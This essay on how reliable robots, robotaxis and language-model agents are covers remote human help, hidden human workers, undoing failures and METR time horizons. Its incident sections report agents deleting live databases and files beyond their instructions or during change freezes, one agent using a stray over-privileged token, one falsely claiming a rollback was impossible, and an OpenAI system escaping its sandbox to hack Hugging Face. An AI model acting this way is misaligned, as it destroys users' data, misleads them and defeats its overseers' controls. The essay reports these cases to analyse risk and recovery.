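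Better tools therefore raised the number of fixed bugs by more than 60%, but cut the failure rate only from 89% to 82%, or about 0.04 of a nine. Newer models also need such tools less. In 2025 the same research group released mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. It fixed 65% of the bugs in another selection from the same benchmark. The bugs differ, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 18%, but most of the gain probably came from better models. Floridi's trade-off seems to apply to software too.

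### Cheap copies and open requests

Arranging software is usually much cheaper than arranging a building. Once a company has built a test environment, it can run a thousand copies and pay only for the computing, whereas each fenced robot cell needs its own fence. Agents can also reuse tools made for programmers, such as automatic tests and interfaces between programs, much as robots use a hospital's existing Wi-Fi. Physical deployments get some of this advantage when their limits are set in software, as Waymo's flood restrictions were.

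The advantage shrinks when an agent works outside its owner's systems. An airline can redesign its booking page without telling the company whose agent uses it, and a tool built for the old page may then fail for every customer at once. Customers' requests are even harder to control. A form can force a customer to choose a date, but somebody who asks an agent to "sort out my trip" may want a cheaper hotel, a refund or advice about a missed connection. A company can refuse such requests or pass them to a person, but the agent then does less of the job.

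The physical tasks hardest to structure are probably those that involve soft materials, private homes or the public. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, and a robot trained on one material may struggle with the next. Families won't keep their furniture in fixed positions for a robot, and a city can't schedule every police stop. For language-model agents, programming tasks with good automatic tests are much easier to structure than office work whose purpose becomes clear only after several questions.

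Companies could show how much of their reliability comes from arranging the environment by publishing the share of work they exclude alongside the success rate on the rest. They could then widen the domain in steps without changing the machine, count every human rescue, and report failures separately for the old and new conditions. If the failure rate in the new conditions quickly fell to the old rate, a narrow start would be a good route to a general machine.

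## How much can remote human help make up for unreliability?

When a company can't keep its machine out of a difficult situation, it can have a person help remotely. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). How much reliability remote staff can add depends on what they do, how quickly they respond, and whether many machines need them at once.

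### Advising, steering and standing in

Most driverless-car companies use remote staff only as advisers, and the vehicle stays in control. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff might suggest how to handle an unusual road closure, but the truck acts on the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility's staff can approve a maneuver that the vehicle has proposed.

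Other companies let remote operators steer. In its reply to Markey, Tesla describes this as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Electrek (2026) found three crashes in which a Tesla got stuck and a remote operator then drove it into something. In one, the operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate per takeover.

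Sometimes a person does the whole job while a machine appears to do it, as in the video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt. Companies can also offer remote operation openly as part of the product. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 Neo humanoid in October 2025, it offered to have an employee guide the robot through chores it didn't know. The buyer gets the chore done, but this doesn't show that the robot can do it without help.

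### Noticing trouble and waiting for an answer

Waymo's remote agents answer questions from the cars rather than watching them. When a car is unsure, it sends a question, and an available agent answers within seconds, then waits for a question from any other car. Waymo told Markey that the car usually resolves the matter before the answer arrives. Answering only when asked spares people hours of watching uneventful driving, but a car won't ask about a problem it doesn't recognize. Nothing would have prompted the Waymos that failed to recognize freeway construction zones to call for help.

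Remote helpers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But a car often requests help because it can't assess the situation, so it may not be able to detect bad advice either.

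A laundry robot can wait for help with a shirt in its gripper, and a three-minute wait loses only three minutes of work. A truck at 65 mph covers 29 meters every second, so it needs a safe way to respond before anyone answers. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the freeway if no help comes. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that just pauses in a traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale. At that level a person has to be ready to take over, whereas a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop.

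Direct steering also needs a fast connection. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 4 meters in that time at 30 mph, and 1.3 meters at Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms from US centers, 250 ms from the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, or steer at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
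| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve maneuvers | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office also worries about these delays when remote workers only give the car advice, but it found no research showing how long a delay would make advice dangerous. A car waiting for advice keeps avoiding obstacles, so the extra tenth of a second it takes to communicate with the Philippines probably matters much less than the seconds an adviser needs to understand the scene.

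### How many machines one person can help

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Their formula is

fan-out = NT / IE + 1

Here NT is the time a robot works acceptably without attention, and IE is the time each intervention takes. If a robot runs for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 30/2 + 1 = 16, because the operator has time to help 15 other robots while the first runs unaided.

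One more nine of reliability, if it makes calls for help ten times rarer, raises the fan-out to 151.

| Time between interventions | Robots per operator | Operators for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 | 63 |
| 5 hours | 151 | 7 |
| 50 hours | 1,501 | 1 |

The first tenfold improvement in reliability reduces the number of operators needed by 56, and the second reduces it by only six more. Once remote help is cheap, a company that considers only wages has little reason to pursue further tenfold improvements.

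Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors shut down in December 2024, seems to have reached that point early. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time in complex cities, and that reducing that share much further wouldn't save a lot of money. Cruise also said that a car triggered a request for help every four or five miles. At 2 to 4%, the formula gives 25 to 50 cars per person, but Cruise reported 15 to 20.

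One reason to employ more people than the formula requires is that calls arrive at uneven intervals. An operator with 16 robots has no spare time, so overlapping calls create a queue. If running and repair times follow exponential distributions, as queueing models usually assume, a stuck robot waits on average 5.4 minutes for help that takes an average of 2 minutes. With eight robots per operator, the wait falls to 1.3 minutes, but the operator is idle about half the time. Sharing calls among a large team, as Waymo does, shortens waits without so much idle time.

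The formula also treats the length of an intervention as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich warn that it grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the formula leaves out false alarms. Logs don't record the operator's mental effort, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure how many robots a person can keep active and calculate the intervention time from that number. If an operator can manage only six of the robots that run for 30 minutes, each intervention takes 6 minutes, even if the operator touches the controls for only two.

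Slowing a robot down can also make it look more independent. Halving its speed may double the time between interventions, and so nearly double the fan-out, even though the robot does no more work per intervention. A company that reports only robots per operator could seem to improve while its robots need as much help per job as before.

### San Francisco's power cut

Large teams can handle many unrelated requests for help, but a shared cause can make all the machines request help at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025 when traffic signals went dark.

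Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. One car can stop several times, so this is not a count of cars, although some news reports described it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

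A high rate of eventual recovery didn't prevent serious delays. San Francisco's county transportation authority reports that Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires (SFCTA, 2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency crews. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

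Extra staff could not easily have solved this. Suppose a power cut reduces the time between interventions from 30 minutes to 4, while each intervention still takes 2 minutes. The fan-out falls from 16 to 3, so the company needs more than five times as many operators. Keeping that many on duty for a rare emergency would remove much of the saving from automation.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. From what he has seen elsewhere in the industry, he suspects that poor systems for sorting requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

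Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that by March Waymo could tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars crossed dark intersections without asking for confirmation. That should help in the next power cut, provided the cars can judge the intersections themselves. It won't help if the wireless network also fails, because then neither the warning nor a human agent's advice can reach a car.

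### What the staffing figures reveal

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mean little because its cars resolve most questions before an agent replies. May Mobility said that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Both objections are reasonable, but a company could address both by publishing the number of requests in which the agent's answer changed what the vehicle did.

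Waymo's other figures do limit how much help the agents could be giving. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drive about 4 million miles in that time. Even without pausing, the agents could spend no more than 11 seconds per mile on average. If the cars average 15 mph, a mile takes 240 seconds, so agents are helping for at most about 4% of the driving time.

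The true share is probably well below that maximum, since agents also have quiet periods and do other work, such as checking whether a car is clean. But the maximum is as high as the top of Cruise's range, so we can't tell from Waymo's staffing alone whether its cars need less help than Cruise's did in 2023.

Robot companies have disclosed a little data on human help during real work, which the driving companies won't publish. Ultra's packing robots run at 96.4% autonomy. If each robot needs a person for the other 3.6% of the time, one operator could in theory look after about 28 of them. Physical Intelligence reports that the Weave data halved interventions per laundry load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. These results come from the companies that sell the robots and models.

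### Software that asks for help

Language-model agents can also hand work to people. A customer-service agent might settle most refund requests and pass the unusual ones to staff. Waiting for help is usually safer here than on a road, because the program can save its progress and pause. The main burden is often the time a person needs to understand the case. If an agent receives 1,000 requests a day and passes on 100 that take 10 minutes each, staff spend about 17 hours on them, roughly a full day's work for two people. If the agent could settle 99% of requests instead of 90%, it would pass on only ten, which would take staff under two hours.

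This assumes that the agent passes on the right cases. Suppose it would get 100 of the 1,000 wrong, and it flags 90 of those along with 90 it would have handled correctly. If staff resolve every flagged case, the service gets 99% of cases right, but half of the cases they review didn't need their help. A more cautious agent would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and staff who get too many of those may stop reading carefully.

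Agents have not been very good at knowing when to ask for help. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents programming tasks with some details removed. The models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, but when they asked for the missing details, their performance improved by up to 74%. Newer models may well ask more sensibly, but the agent that built Karpathy's map in November 2026 still dropped several states and territories without mentioning it.

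A company that doesn't trust its agent to ask for help can have a person watch it or approve each action. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. Better agents may make the problem worse, because a reviewer who sees an error in one of every 1,000 actions, rather than one in ten, may stop reading before an error appears.

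Waymo's system calls on people only for short tasks, so they don't have to keep watch for long periods. The company also checks samples of its human agents' answers and recertifies these agents every six months. A software company could do the same with its reviewers, although reading a language-model agent's long record of work takes more than a few seconds.

### Hidden workers

Some products have used people for much more than occasional rescues. Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI voice system for taking drive-through orders. In 2023 it disclosed that workers in countries such as the Philippines were helping with more than 70% of orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the product eliminated the need for human order-takers. If the system completed at most 30% of orders alone, its reliability without human help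 was at most about 0.15 nines. Customers whose orders were correct would have had no way to know that a person had helped.

US prosecutors made a more extreme allegation in 2025 about Nate, a shopping app whose founder had told investors that AI completed its purchases. They said the app automated effectively none of them.

Customers may not care who took their order, since the service worked. But investors were paying for a machine whose costs would stay low as sales grew, and if most orders need a person, the company has to hire more people for every new restaurant. Hidden help also makes it easy to overestimate what the technology can do, and so how soon it might work without help elsewhere.

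### Concealment or a temporary stage

Karpathy suspected in 2025 that robotaxis rely on people more than passengers realize. He said companies "haven't actually removed the person" but have moved them out of sight, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo's staffing figures contradict him on the amount of labor, because its remote agents do at most a small fraction of the work that drivers would. The power cut gave more support to his view that the cars depend on people, since cars that rarely needed help still blocked streets when they couldn't get an answer.

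The companies reply that the need for help is falling. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had dropped "materially" and that it expected this to continue. Motional says that paths its staff have reviewed can become training data, which should reduce later requests. This is plausible, and Weave's results show it happening on a small scale. But Waymo hasn't published its rate for any year. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and still keeping its exact fleet size private. Outsiders therefore can't update the figure of 43 cars per agent.

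A fall in requests for help wouldn't by itself show that the software had improved. A company can reduce requests by training better software, but also by setting its cars to request help less often. If the cars then go without help they need, crashes or long stops should rise. It is therefore more useful to track minutes of human help per 1,000 miles alongside crashes, stops of two minutes or more, and the longest waits for an answer, comparing the same operating domain from year to year. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance, and regulators could require companies to report these figures.

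Waymo's staffing in February allowed for at most about 176 minutes of remote help per 1,000 miles. If the help actually used per mile fell tenfold over a few years while crashes and long stops also became rarer, remote assistance would look temporary. If it stayed level as the fleet grew, helpers would be a lasting part of the service, and the service's reliability would depend on having enough of them on the day when cars needed the most help. For software agents, the equivalent figures are the share of jobs passed to people and the error rate on the jobs the agent finished alone.

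## Is failure cheaper and easier to undo in software?

Like an agent that nobody checks, any machine needs more nines when its failures are expensive. An exact version of that rule also includes running costs. Suppose a success is worth V, a failure costs L, and every attempt costs c to run. If the machine succeeds with probability p, an average attempt is worth

pV − (1 − p)L − c

The machine is worth using when this is above zero, which means that

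p > (L + c) / (V + L)

If V is 1, L is 1,000 and the running cost is negligible, the required success rate is again 99.9%, or three nines. If a failure loses no more than a success earns, any rate above 50% is enough. People who say that software agents can manage with fewer nines than robots are mostly assuming that L is smaller in software, because somebody can restore yesterday's version of a damaged file.

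### How much a check lowers the requirement

Suppose a company checks every result before it takes effect. The check costs 0.05 and catches 99% of failures, and each caught failure costs 0.1 to redo. The average failure then costs

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

instead of 1,000, and the required success rate falls to (10.1 + 0.05) / (1 + 10.1), or about 91%. The agent needs only one nine because the check supplies the other two.

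| Share of failures caught | Average cost of a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 100 | 99.1% |
| 99% | 10.1 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 55% |

A backup has almost the same effect on the formula. If people can easily and fully reverse 99% of an agent's failures, the average failure again does about a hundredth as much damage.

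The calculation goes wrong when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. A second copy of the same model may spot an arithmetic error, but if both copies misread an instruction in the same way, the checker will approve the mistake. Suppose the checker misses the tenth of failures that come from such shared misunderstandings and catches 99% of the rest. The required success rate then rises from 91% to 99.1%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A test that somebody else wrote, or a database rule that blocks large deletions, is more likely to catch what the agent missed.

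### Dropped boxes and injuries

Many physical failures cost almost nothing. Ambi's sorting machines drop a few packages an hour, and somebody picks them up. Other failures are expensive because they disrupt the work around the robot. Xiaomi's humanoid fails about 37 times a shift, and the cost depends on whether the line stops. If a worker fits the missed nut before the car moves on, the factory loses only a little of the worker's time. If each failure stops the line for two minutes, the factory loses 74 minutes a shift, or about 58 cars at 76 seconds each. Damaged goods usually cost something in between, since a shop can replace a broken glass. But the fire that Ocado blamed on three colliding robots interrupted orders from a whole warehouse.

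A falling humanoid can do harm that money can't repair. Brooks explains that today's humanoids keep their balance by pumping a lot of energy into their motors when they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, that energy swings its metal legs, which can badly injure anyone they hit. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and needs at least eight times the energy, so a small humanoid's safety record is weak evidence of how safe a full-size one would be.

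Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect humanoids to be certified for areas they share with people until someone develops a much safer way for them to walk. His argument rests on physics and on once having stood too close to a Digit robot when it fell, and he offers no injury statistics.

An injury can also do serious damage to the company involved. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country. It then recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut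 about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise corrected the fault with a software update, but the update couldn't restore regulators' trust, especially as the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis. GM blamed cost and competition, so the collision can't account for all of that loss.

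### How software takes back a mistake

In software, people have several chances to stop or reverse a mistake. Suppose an agent has to remove 40 discontinued products from an online shop and update the shop's code.

1. Before the agent starts, the company takes a snapshot, a record of the whole database at one moment. Staff can use it to restore the products later.
2. Version control keeps every saved version of the program, so programmers can compare them and reverse a single change.
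3. The agent does a trial run, in which the software lists what a command would delete without deleting it. A list of 40,000 products would reveal the mistake.
4. If the command would destroy data, the software refuses to run it until a person approves.
5. The database treats the deletions as one transaction. It makes them permanent only when it receives a command to commit, and until then a rollback cancels them all.
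6. The company releases the new program to 1% of customers first, and goes back to the old version if errors increase.

Each of these safeguards has gaps. Some databases can't roll back the deletion of a whole table, for example. Requiring approval works only if the software enforces it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the emails of the safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to wait for her approval, but she believes the agent lost that instruction when it summarized its conversation history to save space.

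Users also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Many products try to block dangerous commands by name, but an agent that can't use the usual delete command can often delete the same file with a line of Python.

YoloFS is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command did and reverse it. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99% with or without YoloFS, but users had to respond to fewer requests with it.

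Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much ordinary backups help by running up to 22 typical mistakes by script on four kinds of database. With the minimum backups that the vendors recommend, they recovered every protected record. On two of the four, however, restoring the data did not remove an unwanted administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

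They then let small language models work on nine kinds of database without preparing any backups. The share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from zero on Cassandra, which automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The share varied about as much between models, from 3% to 17%. MySQL might do better in practice, because the test had cleared a log that could have helped rebuild the data. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table, but that would matter a great deal if the original failed later.

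People outside such tests recover much less. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell the outcome, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. If recovery involved no loss in the first two groups and were impossible in the third, the average loss from a failure would fall from 1,000 to 400. The required success rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99.75%, or 0.4 of a nine. The true reduction is probably larger, since few people complain publicly about failures they can quickly undo.

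### What a backup can't restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The person or agent restoring it must already have permission to do so. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted backup breaks the first condition, while leaked data and sent messages break the third.

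Payments are harder to classify. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible, although a shop can often refund a customer. A refund compensates for the payment but may not undo all its effects, because the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. *Revisable by Design* (2026) compares its classes of agent actions to the saga, a database technique from 1987 that breaks a long job into short transactions and pairs each one with a compensating action. For example, if a hotel booking fails, the program cancels the flight it has already bought, though the traveler may still have to pay a cancellation fee.

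Many of the tools that agents use can have such effects. Waghmare and Sufi cataloged 536 tools and put 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. Those 115 are more than half of the tools outside the safest class. The labels are drafts, though, written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only about half of the ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others moved to a class whose effects are harder to undo.

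Recovery can itself cause harm, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a page, restoring the old snapshot erases the colleague's page too. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reproduced 200 cases in which an agent hit an error after it had already changed something. An agent that continued from there could repeat an action, destroy unrelated data or make a new mistake, such as ordering everything already in the user's shopping cart. Payment companies prevent many repeats by giving each request a unique number and ignoring a second request with the same number. Researchers have focused less on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered reversing outside effects such as payments.

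### What people recovered after real incidents

In five reported cases since July 2025, the outcome depended mostly on whether a copy existed somewhere that the agent couldn't delete.

| Date | What the agent deleted | What came back | Source of the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A live database on the coding platform Replit | The data | Replit's own rollback |
| February 2026 | The database of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, and its automatic snapshots | The data, about a day later | A snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally |
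| April 2026 | The database of the software company PocketOS, and backups stored with it | The data, apparently in full | Separate backups at its hosting company, Railway |
| October 2026 | The finished edit of a Swedish television season | Only the raw footage had survived | No working backup of the edit |
| November 2026 | A law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes | The files | Dropbox's version history |

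Replit's agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, that a rollback was impossible. The rollback worked, but a user who believed the agent might have rebuilt the data by hand unnecessarily.

At DataTalks.Club, a coding agent ran a command to delete cloud infrastructure while relying on an outdated record of what existed. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, paid for a higher level of Amazon support to get help faster. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that he then added more backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion. None of these precautions changed the agent, which makes sense if he expected any agent to make a mistake eventually.

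PocketOS's agent was working on a test system when it had a problem with its credentials. It found a token with far too many permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and that the founder had started reconstructing records from payments, calendars and emails before Railway restored the data. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours and, according to Tom's Hardware, extended this policy after the incident.

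The television case had the worst outcome of the five. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to the production server deleted months of editing on the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both may be partly to blame, since someone gave the agent that access and the failed backup went unnoticed.

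William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude only to renumber some pages, but it deleted files, including his law notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files were recovered because Dropbox kept old versions that the agent could not access.

Probably the most serious incident of 2026 happened in July, when an OpenAI system under test escaped its isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company can replace its passwords and rebuild its servers after a break-in, but it can't restore the secrecy of anything the intruder saw. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

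PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that the hacked company pays for the cleanup in such cases. The break-even rule then gives the wrong answer, because the company deciding whether to run the agent gets V while somebody else bears much of L. California's lawsuit seeks civil penalties, which would move some of the cost back to OpenAI.

### One flaw in every copy

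Copies of an agent can all fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the company has about one a day and rarely more than five. If they all come from one shared flaw, it has 1,000 failures on about one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. Both cases average one failure a day, so the break-even rule treats them alike unless L also changes. If each failure requires restoring a database, a team that can restore five a day would need 200 days to restore all 1,000. Customers would wait much longer than if the failures were independent, so each failure would cost more.

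Speed makes this worse. The number of actions an agent fleet takes before anybody intervenes is roughly

copies × actions per minute × minutes until somebody notices and stops them

The warehouse robot makes a pick about every 29 seconds, so a worker nearby could stop it after the first broken glass. Cross describes a coding agent that deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, after its user had told it to change only a test copy. In the Hugging Face case, according to PYMNTS, about 700 agents allegedly took 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported. Agents often don't report the problem. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that describe the agent's reaction, 68% say it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

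A delay such as Railway's 48 hours helps because it slows down only the step that nobody can reverse, while the agent works at full speed on everything else. Staged release limits the damage from shared flaws. If only 1% of the copies get a new version, a flaw in it causes ten failures instead of 1,000. But a flaw that depends on something rare, such as the last day of a leap year, may not appear until every copy has the update.

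Robots with the same software can fail together too, as the Waymo cars did at freeway construction sites, but a physical fleet usually grows more slowly because each robot has to be built. Software has the advantage that a company can send a repair to every copy at once. This limits future losses but doesn't recover data that the flawed copies have already leaked.

### Where the line runs

The harm from a failure depends more on whether people can reverse it than on whether it happens in a computer. Dropping a package or deleting a file that has a good backup does little harm, but crushing someone's leg or leaking a medical record does lasting harm. Karpathy's claim that the harm from software is almost unbounded applies much better to the leak than to a bad edit under version control.

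The size of a failure matters as well as whether it can be undone. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline couldn't unsend the advice, but a tribunal ordered it to pay only about C$800. The Swedish producers could recreate their season from the raw footage, but only by repeating months of work. L in the break-even rule therefore has to include both the harm that remains and the time and money needed to repair the rest.

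Software has a real advantage because an exact copy of a database costs very little, whereas an injury to a pedestrian can't be undone by restoring a copy. More digital work than physical work can be made reversible, and at lower cost. But somebody has to make the copy before the mistake and keep it where the agent can't access it. An agent that edits a draft under version control may be useful with one or two nines of reliability (90% or 99%). If the same agent can send the draft to customers, it may need several more nines.

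Existing incident records can't properly test whether failure is cheaper and easier to undo in software. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes a registry of 487 records covering both software agents and physical machines. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 caused real harm, but harmless failures rarely reach a public registry. Too few records give financial losses for analysis, and the registry doesn't record how many jobs agents completed without trouble. Raw counts from inside companies would not be enough either. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at AI labs, most with no known harm outside the labs.

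Severity scores can understate how much more harm some failures do than others. Rabanser and colleagues give a severe violation four times the weight of a minor one, but it could be a thousand or more times worse in money lost or people injured. They do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good average behavior can't hide a rare disaster.

A useful record would state whether each failure could be undone, how long it took to notice, how many copies were involved, and the total cost of damage and repair to everyone affected. Operators would also have to report how many jobs or hours their systems ran, and include failures they fixed easily. Researchers could then compare robots and software separately for reversible and irreversible failures. If reversible failures were cheap in both, and irreversible ones similarly expensive, a company could base its reliability target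 on what a system can destroy or disclose. If robot failures still cost far more than software failures within each group, robots would warrant a stricter standard.

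## How reliable are language-model agents on long tasks?

The best agents can now finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, succeeding about half the time when a program can check the result. They do much worse on ordinary work, failing more than half the time when OpenAI's own researchers give them tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both success rates are well below 90%, the first "nine" of reliability, and nobody has measured the length of tasks that agents can complete 99% of the time.

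### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a given success rate. Length here measures difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, since agents usually work several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail.

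METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the length of task that the agent completes with probability p:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 3.2 hours. At p = 0.8, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/5 and 1/β is about 1.16. At p = 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so the 99% horizon is about 5 minutes. Toby Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, gives about 14 minutes from the same 50% horizon.

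| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Horizon with constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 75 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 19 seconds | 83 seconds |
| 99.99% | 1.3 seconds | 8 seconds |

If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, each additional nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) cuts the length of task an agent can handle by a factor of about 10, or about 14 on METR's curve. So an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days may be dependable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

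The 99% estimate depends heavily on the 80% horizon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. If the 16-hour agent had the same ratio, its 99% horizon would be about 22 seconds instead of 5 minutes.

Part of this large gap came from a modeling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. METR says the mistake had generally made 80% horizons too short. The curve is still sensitive to a few odd failures on easy tasks. To test this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell even though the record had only improved, because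 the curve no longer had to slope gently enough to allow for failures on short tasks.

### Why METR gives no 99% figure

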